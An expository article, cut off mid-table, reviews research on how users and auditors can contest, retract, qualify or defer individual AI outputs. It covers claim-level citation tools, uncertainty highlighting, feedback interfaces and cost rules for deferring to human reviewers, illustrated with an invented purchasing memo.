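# How users and auditors can contest, retract or qualify individual AI outputs

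## What it means to contest, retract, qualify or defer an output

AI systems sometimes make mistakes when they answer questions, summarise documents, recommend purchases or help institutions decide who gets a loan. Researchers in law, design and computer science use the word *contestability* for people's ability to dispute a system's output with a real chance of getting it corrected. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) traces the idea to appeals, complaints and counterclaims against judicial, administrative and political decisions. Scholars now extend that tradition to software that helps settle matters such as credit and employment.

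Most of that scholarship concerns decisions about people. But much of what people get from AI is text, and a single page may contain twenty claims, one of them false. The unit of dispute is therefore the *output*, meaning one identifiable thing an AI system produced, whether a claim, an answer, a recommendation or a decision.

To *contest* an output is to dispute it and ask someone to reconsider it. To *retract* it is to withdraw it openly, with or without a correction, so that it no longer counts as asserted. To *qualify* it is to leave it standing with a limit, doubt or condition attached. To *defer* it is to hold it back, or pass it to a person, until someone has reviewed it. Contesting is a request and does not by itself change the output's standing, but the other three acts do.

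### A purchasing memo

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. An office manager with a budget of 45,000 euros asks an AI assistant whether to buy 1,000 units of a machine part. The assistant has access to the supplier's price list, a signed email from the supplier and a trade directory, and it writes this memo:

> The unit price is 40 euros. 1,000 units therefore cost 40,000 euros. This fits the budget of 45,000 euros. We should place the order. Delivery by June is possible. The factory is in Linz.

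| Claim in the memo | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The unit price is 40 euros | The price list |
| 1,000 units cost 40,000 euros | The unit price |
| The cost fits the budget | The total cost and the 45,000 euro limit |
| We should place the order | The fit with the budget |
| Delivery by June is possible | The price list and, separately, the signed email |
| The factory is in Linz | The trade directory, which has no connection with the price list |

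The total and the two lines after it are *dependent claims*, meaning claims derived from or justified by another claim. If the supplier withdraws the price list, only some of the six claims lose their support.

The manager contests the unit price by replying that the list looks like last year's. The assistant retracts the price by saying that it no longer stands by the figure of 40 euros, even if it has no better one. It qualifies the price by adding "if this list is still in force". It defers the recommendation by withholding it until someone in purchasing has phoned the supplier.

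### Who can perform each act

Anyone can contest an output, and a user does it in the next message. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) sorts challenges by their target: the truth of a claim, the grounds for it, the competence behind it, its fit with established knowledge, the right to give advice at all, and the harm the advice could do. "That is false" and "you are not qualified to advise on this" both contest an output, but checking a source can settle only the first.

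An affected person, someone about whom an AI-supported decision or claim is made, is in a weaker position. A rival supplier who loses the order may never learn that an assistant wrote a memo. The procedure that *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* takes from Lyons and colleagues therefore starts well before any complaint. After the decision, the person receives notice of it, notice that they may contest it, an explanation, and some means of lodging the challenge. The review comes last, and someone who misses the first notice will probably never reach it.

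An auditor contests from outside the conversation, with records and samples that a user rarely has. Others also contest from outside. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 real disputes and found four kinds of challenger: affected individuals, public-interest groups, collectives of workers or professionals, and regulators. They count something as contestation only if it puts an explicit demand to an identifiable party. Quietly working around a system is resistance rather than contestation, because it holds nobody to account. Individual outputs and decisions were one of five targets they found; people also contested system designs, contexts of use, institutional practices and environmental effects. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an entire algorithm for A-level grades, not just the correction of individual grades.

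Retraction is open to fewer people. Philosophers of language treat it as a speech act, something done by speaking, like promising or giving an order. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, holds that speakers can take back only their own speech acts. In her view, a parent who says of a rude child "he takes it back" is inviting the child to retract. An organisation remains the same speaker when its leaders change, so Amnesty International could withdraw an award in 2018 that it had conferred under a different secretary general in 2009. A journal that retracts a plagiarised article takes back its own act of publishing, while the author stays committed to what the article claims.

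Under this rule, the manager, the rival supplier and the auditor can all contest the price of 40 euros, but none of them can retract it. The assistant can, or the company that runs it, if the company is considered the real speaker. Whether a language model is a speaker in the philosophical sense is an open question, but it mostly doesn't need to be settled in practice. When a figure is retracted, readers need to know that whoever issued it no longer stands behind it.

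The ability to qualify or defer an output depends more on controlling how it is delivered than on having written it. A model can note a doubt as it writes. The company running it can add a notice to the page, and an auditor can do so if the company allows it, much as journal editors attach warnings to articles they did not write. To defer an output, a model can stop and refer the question to a person, a company can send every order above a certain sum to a purchasing officer, and a manager can hold back a memo. A person affected by the output can usually only ask for a delay.

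In a model's actual replies, these acts are harder to tell apart. Alnasser and colleagues recorded whether a model, once challenged, maintained its claim, modified it, abandoned it or replaced it. Abandoning a claim corresponds to retracting it without a correction, replacing it corresponds to retracting it with one, and modifying it comes close to qualifying it. They found that 59% of the responses containing an explicit apology kept the original claim, so an apology doesn't show which of these happened. Two expert annotators who labelled 100 responses agreed on what happened to the claim in only 69% of them, and much of their disagreement was about how far a claim had changed. Even trained readers, then, have trouble telling a qualified claim from one that merely has softer wording around it. Advice to "consult a lawyer" can also be mistaken for deferral, but the claim has already reached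 the user and nobody has arranged a review.

### Silent correction, deletion and open retraction

Suppose the true price is 48 euros. The assistant might change the figure in the shared file without telling anyone, which is a silent correction. The memo could also be deleted, or it could stay in the folder with the price marked as withdrawn and a reason given. A colleague who copied "40 euros" into a spreadsheet on Monday and looks at the folder again on Thursday can tell that the figure was an error only in the last case.

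Academic publishing has examples of silent correction. *Academ-AI* (2024) documents articles that were published with the phrase "Regenerate response", left over from a chatbot's interface. In one, the phrase disappeared between July and September 2023 and no formal correction followed. In another, the phrase was replaced by a statement that the author had used AI only for proof-reading, and by November 2024 that statement had been removed too. A third carried a note that the article had reappeared with unspecified "minor changes" that did not affect its academic content. *Academ-AI* classes this case as closer to a stealth correction than to a formal one, since the publisher had decided for readers that nothing important was different.

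Journals also have a set procedure for doing this openly. *Amending the Scientific Record*, from the publisher MDPI, quotes the definition of retraction from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. It says that a retraction corrects the literature and alerts readers that they cannot rely on an article's findings. Under the policy in JARCS's *Corrections and Retraction*, one of many that follow COPE, the retracted article normally stays online with a "Retracted" watermark and a note giving the reason. While an investigation is under way, editors can publish an "expression of concern", which is a qualification in the sense used here. Under Elsevier's policy *Article withdrawal*, even that notice stays in the permanent record after the matter is settled, though the editor may update it.

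Philosophers similarly distinguish retracting a statement from erasing it. For Caponetto, a retraction ends the statement's commitments from that moment on but cannot undo the fact that it was made. Saying "I never said that" is therefore a denial, which avoids responsibility for the statement, while a retraction accepts it. Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, agrees that retracting differs from deleting and adds that a speaker can retract a claim without asserting the opposite, and while still privately believing the claim.

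Caponetto and Kukla differ on two points that matter for AI: the audience for a retraction and the speaker's later conduct. Caponetto asks that the retraction reach the relevant audience, usually the original one. Kukla holds that a retraction changes things for everyone, so nobody can retract to one person and go on as before with others. An assistant that withdraws a claim in one conversation and repeats it in others would fail Kukla's test. Now suppose the assistant withdraws the price of 40 euros but still relies on the total of 40,000. Caponetto would call the retraction defective but still effective, whereas Kukla holds that a speaker who keeps using a withdrawn claim has not retracted it. Kukla's stricter standard seems better for machine-written text, because a reader may see the total without seeing the line that withdrew the price.

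### Contesting a claim and contesting a decision

Whether the unit price is 40 euros is a question of fact that a current price list answers. Whether to place the order depends on facts and also on what the company wants, what its rules permit and what the law allows, so answering the first question doesn't settle the second. If the price is actually 44 euros, the memo's first claim is false, but the order still fits the budget. Even if every figure is correct, the order could be wrong because company policy requires three competing quotes.

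*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which an automated decision, such as a loan decision, can be correct. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if *y* is 1 and refuse if *y* is 0. The lender cannot observe *y* in advance, so it works from features *x*, such as salary, and lends when the probability of repayment given those features, *p(x)*, exceeds a threshold τ. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it follows this rule with the true probability and the true features. In practice, the lender uses an estimate of *p* and the features it has on file, and either may be wrong.

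In an invented example, a lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.8. One applicant's true features give a probability of 0.9, but her file records only half her salary, so the model estimates 0.6 and the lender rejects her. She can contest the decision on epistemic grounds because her true features warranted a loan under the lender's own rule. Another applicant has a correct file and a true probability of 0.7. His rejection is epistemically correct even if he would have repaid the loan. He has a normative ground for contesting it, but to use it he needs evidence not included in the lender's features.

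Both definitions hold lenders to their own principles. A person might also challenge the principles themselves, for example by arguing that 0.8 is too strict or that some feature is unlawful. The paper acknowledges such disputes but sets them aside. They show most clearly that contesting a decision involves more than contesting a claim. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the person as needing "a credible second look", meaning an impartial reconsideration on a defined timeline, with an explanation and a remedy, by reviewers who can see the record and whose jurisdiction does not depend on the provider's goodwill. In some cases the law grants a right to contest, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does for certain automated decisions.

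### Contestation and recourse

People who receive an unwelcome decision often get advice instead of a review. *Algorithmic recourse* is guidance on what to change to get a better decision next time, such as "pay off your outstanding loans and apply again". Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by their starting assumptions. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the decision was correct and changes their circumstances, while someone who contests it maintains that it was wrong and wants it changed. The rival supplier gets recourse if the manager tells it to cut its price by three euros next time, but it contests the decision if it shows that the assistant misread its quote.

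Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse concerns future decisions and presumes cooperation, while contestation concerns a past decision and is adversarial, since the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error. Both can draw on *counterfactual explanations*, statements of how the result would have changed if some fact about the person had been different, but they need different facts. For recourse, the fact has to be one the person can change, such as having one more year of work experience. For contestation, the most useful facts are those that should never have counted, such as race, and people mostly cannot change them. An institution that chooses one counterfactual to disclose will therefore tend to support only one of these purposes. Recourse also puts the burden of change on the applicant, which is misplaced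 if the decision was unfair.

### A broad and a narrow account of contestability

Alfrink and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, give the best-known broad account. On their view a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, from design onwards, and not only after a decision. From a review of the literature they drew five features that such a system has:

- built-in safeguards, such as a second automated system outside the organisation whose disagreement sends a case to human review;
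- interactive control, so that people can correct or override a decision or add context to the data behind it;
- explanations of the system's behaviour, which should also justify why the decision is a good one;
- human review and intervention requests, handled by someone with the authority to change the result;
- tools for scrutiny, mainly documentation, for affected people and third parties.

Alfrink and colleagues' framework includes six development practices: safeguards set before building starts, such as impact assessments; "agonistic" development, in which affected people can argue over data and modelling choices; quality assurance during development; quality assurance after deployment; risk mitigation, such as training users; and third-party oversight. They present the framework as preliminary. They built it from a small set of papers, many of which had not tested their recommendations,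 and left validation in practice to later work.

Huang and Grote think Alfrink's account of contestability puts too much into one concept. They define contestability narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that an institution revoke a decision about them. "Revoke" here also covers reviewing, correcting or reconsidering the decision, and running the procedure again. They would treat many of Alfrink's concerns as questions of justification, meaning whether anyone should use the model on a whole population, because the evidence for that (error rates, validation studies) is of little help to a person contesting their own rejection.

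The narrow account has the better focus for disputes over individual outputs, but information alone doesn't get anyone a hearing. Huang and Grote allow for this by calling the information only "a basis" and treating the legal guardrails as background conditions. Much of Alfrink and colleagues' account spells out those conditions: a channel for the request and a reviewer with the power to act on it.

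The narrow account also sets a higher standard of evidence for overturning a result than for starting a review, and requires only the lower standard. Huang and Grote had laypeople and fully automated decisions in mind, so their definition as worded excludes a manager querying a line in a memo, but the two standards also apply to that case. A price list dated last year is enough reason to review the figure of 40 euros, but replacing the figure requires stronger evidence, such as a current quote from the supplier.

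## Interfaces for checking and disputing a single claim

To dispute the price of 40 euros, the manager needs software that separates that line from the other five in the memo and shows the price list it came from. The software must then accept an objection with a reason, pass it to someone who can act on it, and later show the outcome. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones work.

### Splitting an answer and finding its evidence

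Ordinary citations point to a whole paper or passage and leave readers to work out which assertion it supports. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) describes a question-answering tool for researchers that links individual claims instead. Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists the claims in each paper, paragraph by paragraph. Each claim must be a single statement that is faithful to the text, makes sense out of context and can be checked against evidence. The software then attaches the sentences in the paper that most resemble the claim, along with the sentences next to them.

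When a user asks a question, one model writes an ordinary answer and another splits it into claims. The tool selects the paper claims relevant to the question, and a model pairs each claim in the answer with a paper claim that means the same thing. When the reader clicks a claim, most of the answer turns grey and the matching paper claim stands out in a side panel with its evidence. Relevant paper claims that the answer left out appear in red, whereas a citation cannot show what an answer omits.

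The tool splits text into claims imperfectly. In 50 biomedical abstracts where human annotators had marked the claims, it recovered 88% of them. In 50 paragraphs from another dataset, whose reference claims came from an older language model, it recovered 62%. Readers cannot click on a claim that the tool misses. The tests did not measure how often the tool paired an answer's claim with the right claim in a paper. The team chose the similarity threshold for flagging weak evidence by trying it on five examples, and set it leniently so that users would not get so many warnings that they started ignoring them.

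Even perfect matching shows only that a claim agrees with its source. If last year's price list says 40 euros, the memo's first line matches it exactly but is still out of date. Conversely, a matching tool might well mark the total of 40,000 euros as unsupported, even though it follows from the price, because the assistant calculated it and no document contains it.

### Getting readers to check

Showing the evidence for a claim helps only if the reader uses it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* reports on a research review that distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and acting differently as a result. The review found that warnings about AI errors had weak and mixed effects, and that most studies had measured reliance on the AI, while few had measured doubt or checking directly.

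The layout of citations affects how people check. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay with the help of a chatbot that cited web pages. Each person saw one of four layouts:

- a list of sources that stayed hidden until the reader opened it;
- a card that appeared when the pointer rested on a citation;
- a list at the foot of each answer;
- a sidebar in which each source stood level with the sentence that cited it.

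People with the hidden list spent the most time reading sources, 69 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for those with hover cards. He and Liu suggest that the deliberate act of opening the list commits people to reading. Users of the other layouts may also have had less need to open sources because they could see a snippet without clicking. In every group, people opened sources only a few times, though the chatbot showed each of them about 26 citations.

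None of the layouts had a significant effect on trust. The sidebar seemed to help with the essays when there were many citations and to hinder when there were few. Its users' critical-thinking scores rose with the number of citations, while scores in the other groups mostly stayed flat or fell. This result is less certain than the reading times, because a language model scored the essays and the number of citations depended on how each conversation went. He and Liu also required everyone to cite at least four sources, which gave participants a reason to look at them that ordinary readers lack.

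The form of the evidence matters too. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to each check fifteen AI-generated answers about news articles on threatened animals. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against three passages picked by a search algorithm, and a third against an explanation written by a language model.

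| Checking aid | Average time | Judgements that were right | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column is estimated from the others. If *a* is the share of answers accepted, *c* is the share of correct judgements and 30% of the answers are wrong, then the share of wrong answers accepted is (*a* − *c* + 0.3) / 0.6. Irons and colleagues directly tested how well people spotted wrong answers, and the group given the model's explanation did significantly worse than the other two. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because this group also accepted nearly all the correct answers. People given the retrieved passages were more inclined to reject answers and, by the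 same arithmetic, rejected about one correct answer in six.

The prompt told the model to justify the answer, while participants read that "a different AI" would check it and say whether it was correct, so the explanations were not a fair test of a model as a checker. A model that gave the case for and against might do less harm, though Irons and colleagues expect some over-reliance to remain. Of the three aids, retrieved passages seem the best choice for simple facts such as a unit price. For answers that summarised or listed several things, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation, and passages may leave out something the reader needs.

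KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes Thinking-box, an aid that interrupts readers with prompts to check individual sentences, based on a list of common patterns in AI errors, and leaves the verdict to them. In a study with 16 people, it improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but it took more time and mental effort than verdicts from a model. The lab's project page gives no figures for these effects. The lab also claims that the tool builds lasting habits of checking, which would take a longer follow-up to establish.

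### Doubt that changes nothing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that people can become more doubtful without acting on their doubts. They asked 26 NASA scientists and engineers to edit two drafts of about 300 words each, written by a language model. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Each participant edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that showed the source text behind a sentence, much as commercial chatbots do.

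Average trust in the model was significantly lower with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary interface (4.22). The team measured reliance by dividing the number of word edits by the length of the longer version and subtracting the result from 1, so a score of 1 means an untouched draft. Reliance did not differ significantly, at 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface.

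Lack of time seems to have been a large part of the reason. Participants had about twenty minutes for each task, and new questions took about 90 seconds to answer. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable, and some found it cluttered on a laptop screen. Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that people fall back on quick judgements when checking takes effort. Participants also got little feedback on whether their edits made the text more accurate, which made it hard to learn when their doubts were justified.

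However, the reliance measure counts edits, not errors left in the text. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct will leave it alone, and one participant made no edits but asked questions to verify the answers. The study therefore shows that lower trust did not lead to more editing, but it does not show that people kept claims they believed were wrong. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The remaining data therefore probably understate how much slow responses discourage checking.

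PaperTrail let people inspect a claim, but its panels had no control for marking it as wrong. Participants who doubted a claim could edit the draft or ask another question, but neither action recorded that they had disputed it.

### Saying what is wrong

Chatbot users can always type an objection, but few do. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of just over a million ChatGPT conversations in which about 4% contained any feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". Many of the other conversations presumably gave no cause for complaint, so the figure doesn't show how often users notice an error and say nothing.

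To find out what holds people back, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. They identified four barriers, each involving a failure by the chatbot and a response from the user that makes things worse:

- *Common ground.* The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat, which discards everything established so far.
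- *Verifiability.* The chatbot invents facts or sources, and checking them takes so much effort that the user settles for a quick look.
- *Communication.* The chatbot doesn't ask what an unclear objection means, and the user struggles to put the problem into words.
- *Informativeness.* The chatbot does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again", which gives it almost nothing to work with.

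Four of the five less experienced users had not known that they could give a chatbot feedback at all.

The team then built FeedbackGPT, which adds seven aids to a chat window without changing the model. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, return to an earlier version, or open a side conversation in which the model generates clarifying questions. They can also use ready-made instructions, get advice on wording their feedback before sending it, ask how the model interpreted it, and compare two versions side by side.

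Twenty people wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of their feedback messages referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% specified what to change, compared with 66%. The messages were more than twice as long with FeedbackGPT, though some of the extra length may be highlighted text that the software copied into them. Clarity did not improve significantly, although participants felt they expressed themselves better. They rated the finished texts about the same, and nine felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

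These were writing tasks, such as a fellowship application, in which participants drew on their own experience and knew what they wanted to say. Disputing a fact is harder because the person may suspect an error without knowing the right answer. Highlighting and commenting should still help, since they tie the objection to one claim. But an interface for factual disputes would also need to record the kind of objection, because a reviewer who sees only "wrong" has to guess what to check. "This price is wrong", "this price is out of date" and "the price list doesn't say this" each require a different check.

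### Sending the objection and reporting back

Chat products commonly offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These rate a whole answer, so a thumbs-down on the memo does not identify the price as the problem. According to Sharma and colleagues, methods for training models on human preferences mostly rely on coarse signals like this, and the buttons don't show users how their ratings are used. A rating may influence a later model, but it does not correct the memo or show other readers that someone has objected. Users can also type an objection into the chat and get an immediate reply, but from the same model that made the claim.

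Sharma and colleagues recommend showing people what their feedback achieves beyond the next reply. They cite research on organisations that found people give more feedback when its benefits are clear.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure for software that helps large groups deliberate. A language model drafts a group statement from participants' opinions, and the software links each clause to the contributions that seem to have shaped it. It scores how similar each contribution is to the clause, then regenerates the clause without that contribution to see whether it changes. The second test matters because a contribution can resemble a clause without having influenced it.

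A participant who thinks a clause misrepresents their contribution can flag it. The challenge contains the clause, the original contribution and an explanation of up to 100 words. To prevent flooding, each person can normally submit up to three challenges per round, but people whose views are less common in the group can submit more. The software offers two or three alternative wordings on request. Reviewing a challenge should take no more than four hours, and unresolved disputes go to a human facilitator. The system logs every challenge and its resolution so that others can audit them.

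Zaghouani works through a case in which 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 of them argue for disability access. One of the 12 objects that the draft statement mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out their main point, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The software produces three alternatives, the participant picks one, and the software rescores the revised statement and records the change. The facilitator doesn't need to step in, but the whole group still has to vote to endorse the final statement.

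Nobody has tested this procedure. Zaghouani presents it as a framework and describes how to evaluate it, including by comparing it with a version that lacks the dispute mechanism. The four-hour target looks doubtful for large groups. By Zaghouani's own estimates, the facilitator's review would take half an hour for 500 participants, four hours for 5,000 and more than a day for 50,000.

The procedure would also need changes before it could handle factual disputes. In the transport example, the person who objects knows best what they meant, so it makes sense to let them choose the new wording. The manager is not an authority on the price of a machine part, so offering three alternative sentences would not help. Someone would have to get the current price list from the supplier.

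## Qualifying, withholding and deferring a doubtful claim

While the manager waits for a current price list, the assistant can keep the 40-euro price in the memo with a warning, make it vaguer, leave it out, or hold the memo back until a purchasing officer has checked the price. A warning leaves the reader to deal with the doubt, an omission deprives the reader of the claim, and a deferral takes up the officer's time. To choose among these options, the assistant needs an estimate of how likely the claim is to be wrong.

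### Scoring a single claim

A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment as it writes, and the simplest uncertainty scores come from these probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of a word's fragments and subtracts it from 1. If a word has two fragments with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.4. But a correct word can get a high uncertainty score just because the model could have continued the sentence in several other ways. One can also ask the model how confident it is, though models tend to overstate their confidence.

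A method that takes more compute is to have the model answer the same question many times and count how many answers support the claim. If eight of ten answers fail to support it, its uncertainty is 0.8. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on network to predict this figure from the model's internal activations during a single answer, which is 10 to 20 times faster. The network also marks where each claim begins and ends. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", "Polish physicist" gets 0.08 and "1901" gets 0.81 (she won the physics prize in 1903). In tests on five models, the network gave an uncertain claim a higher score than a certain one 91% to 94% of the time.

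However, the add-on network learns to predict whether the model's answers agree with each other, so an error that the model repeats every time gets a low score. If the assistant is given last year's price list, it will give the outdated price of 40 euros in every sample.

### Highlights and hedges

Software can hedge any claim whose uncertainty score passes some threshold by adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier studies that only some highlights and hedges help people rely on AI appropriately.

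*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of displaying a factuality score, which runs from 0 (contradicted by the source) to 1 (fully supported). The first coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, the second coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third printed the score next to each part. Each style had one version that scored phrases and another that scored single terms. In the first experiment, 104 IBM employees compared an answer about Beyoncé's films with a source text. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. Another 104 employees took part in a second experiment with a medical or human-resources question.

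Everyone rated the plain answer first and then all six highlighted versions. Colouring every phrase raised average trust in the system from 2.63 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second. People in the second experiment also ranked all the versions and clearly preferred the one with every phrase coloured.

The evidence that highlighting made checking easier is weaker. People in the first experiment rated the answer easier to check with every phrase coloured (4.74, against 4.29 for the plain answer), but in the second the difference was small and not significant (5.03 against 4.81). Colouring or numbering every term made checking feel harder in the second experiment, perhaps because those answers contained 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first. Do and colleagues didn't measure whether people found more errors. The plain answer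 also always came first, so people had already read the text when they rated the highlighted versions.

Villavicencio and colleagues measured what 192 people without medical jobs did when given eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

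Shading uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, possibly because readers assumed the unshaded words had been checked. The shading reflected only how predictable each word was. People who saw step-by-step scores checked less. They clicked on a source link for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without scores. No format significantly improved accuracy, and all four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right.

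However, the formats differed in layout as well as level of detail. The step-by-step version arranged the answer as a diagram of arguments for and against, and this layout may have discouraged checking more than the scores did. One participant in this group hadn't verified anything because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

### Why hiding doubt can raise trust

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared highlighting with hiding. The study used ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, in which human annotators had labelled every fact as true or false. On average, 43% of the facts were false. Each of 148 IBM employees saw one of five versions of a biography and then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page to check.

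| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts removed, leaving "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Trust was significantly higher in the last two versions than in the other three. For judgements, those two versions differed significantly only from the version that highlighted the false parts. In the vague version, a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move "to another country in the 1950s".

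People trusted the system more when it hid doubtful claims, and in this experiment the extra trust was justified. People had labelled the claims, so the software removed or blurred only false ones. Readers of the last two versions therefore saw text with no known errors, and they rated it as more correct (about 3.8, compared with 3.15 for the plain version). Readers of the highlighted version saw every error, marked in orange. They may have wondered why a system that could identify its errors had printed them, as participants in an earlier study of highlighted code did.

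Highlighting raised trust for Do and colleagues but not for Do and Geyer, probably largely because the studies were designed differently. Do and colleagues' participants had just read an unmarked, half-wrong answer and could see the colours as an improvement, whereas Do and Geyer's participants had no plain version for comparison. In the first of the two earlier experiments, 87 of the 104 participants had rated the plain answer's accuracy at or below the midpoint of the scale, and their trust rose when the colours confirmed the errors. The other 17 had rated it higher, and their trust fell. Both changes are in the right direction, but the analysis was exploratory, and people with extreme first ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway.

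Hiding doubtful facts is riskier with a realistic scoring method. For example, if a biography has 34 facts, 15 of them false, and the software removes 12 of the false facts and 3 of the true ones, the reader sees 19 facts, with nothing to mark the 3 false ones as doubtful. A reader who trusts this text as much as an error-free one trusts it too much. Do and Geyer acknowledge that they assumed accurate scores, and they exclude high-stakes decisions from their findings.

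Hiding a claim also makes the output harder to contest, since readers can't dispute a claim they never saw. The "[..]" at least shows that something is missing, and Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal the hidden text by pointing at it. A vague sentence doesn't show that anything is missing, and it may also be useless. If the memo says the part costs "some tens of euros", that isn't wrong, but the manager can't tell whether 1,000 units fit the budget.

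### Coverage and selective risk

Withholding claims involves a trade-off between *coverage*, the share of outputs that the system releases, and *selective risk*, the error rate among the released outputs.

Suppose an assistant has written 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. Sixty claims have an uncertainty below 0.2, and 3 of those are wrong. Another 25 are between 0.2 and 0.5, with 6 wrong, and the remaining 15 are above 0.5, with 11 wrong.

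| Rule | Released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct claims withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| Release below 0.5 | 85 | 9 | 85% | 10.6% | 4 |
| Release below 0.2 | 60 | 3 | 60% | 5% | 23 |

The threshold of 0.5 withholds 11 errors and 4 correct claims. Tightening it to 0.2 withholds 6 more errors, but also 19 more correct claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do and how much the reader needs the missing claims. The model made the remaining three errors with confidence, so an even stricter threshold might not catch them.

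Both numbers are averages, and an average can hide large differences between groups. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that release a classifier's confident predictions and send the rest to a person. They used chest X-rays, with the rarer of two classes making up about 3% of the training images. When the target was to release 90% of predictions, the methods sent a person about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. If those cases went unanswered, the people with the rarer condition would lose the most.

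### When to pass a claim to a person

Deferral is worthwhile when the system's expected error cost exceeds the reviewer's expected error cost plus the cost of the review. If the system is wrong with probability *p*, the reviewer with probability *q*, an error costs *c* and a review costs *r*, the rule is to defer when

*c* × *p* > *c* × *q* + *r*

Suppose a wrong unit price would cost the manager's company 400 euros in cancellation fees, and the assistant has a 15% chance of being wrong. Releasing the price then has an expected cost of 60 euros. A purchasing officer who phones the supplier has a 2% chance of getting it wrong, which adds an expected 8 euros to the 30 euros her time costs. Deferring to her has a lower expected cost, 38 euros, so the assistant should defer. If the doubtful claim were the factory's location and a mistake would cost only 10 euros, then with the same probabilities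 the expected cost would be 1.50 euros for releasing it and 30.20 euros for a review, so the assistant should release it.

Research on *learning to defer*, which trains software to choose between its own answer and a person's, often uses only part of this rule. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which minimises the errors of whichever party decides each case. This objective omits the cost of review, though developers can limit deferrals by setting a coverage target.

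*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of review but assumes that reviewers are always right. Its system sorts answers by a confidence level, such as how many repeated answers agree, and has to learn how accurate each level is. It learns only from reviewed answers, because nobody checks the ones it releases. A few lucky results early on could make a level look safe, and the system would then stop collecting the evidence that might correct the mistake. To prevent this, the algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate, so it defers more at the start. The extra loss from having to learn grows with the logarithm of the number of queries if every level's accuracy is clearly above or below the point where deferral is worthwhile, and roughly with the square root in the worst case.

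### Busy, tired and agreeable reviewers

The 38-euro figure for the officer is based on her being available, alert and independent of the assistant. In the table, one of these conditions changes at a time, and releasing the price still costs 60 euros.

| Officer's situation | Expected error cost | Cost of review | Total | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, alert and independent | 8 euros | 30 euros | 38 euros | Defer |
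| Twelfth place in her queue | 8 euros | 54 euros | 62 euros | Release |
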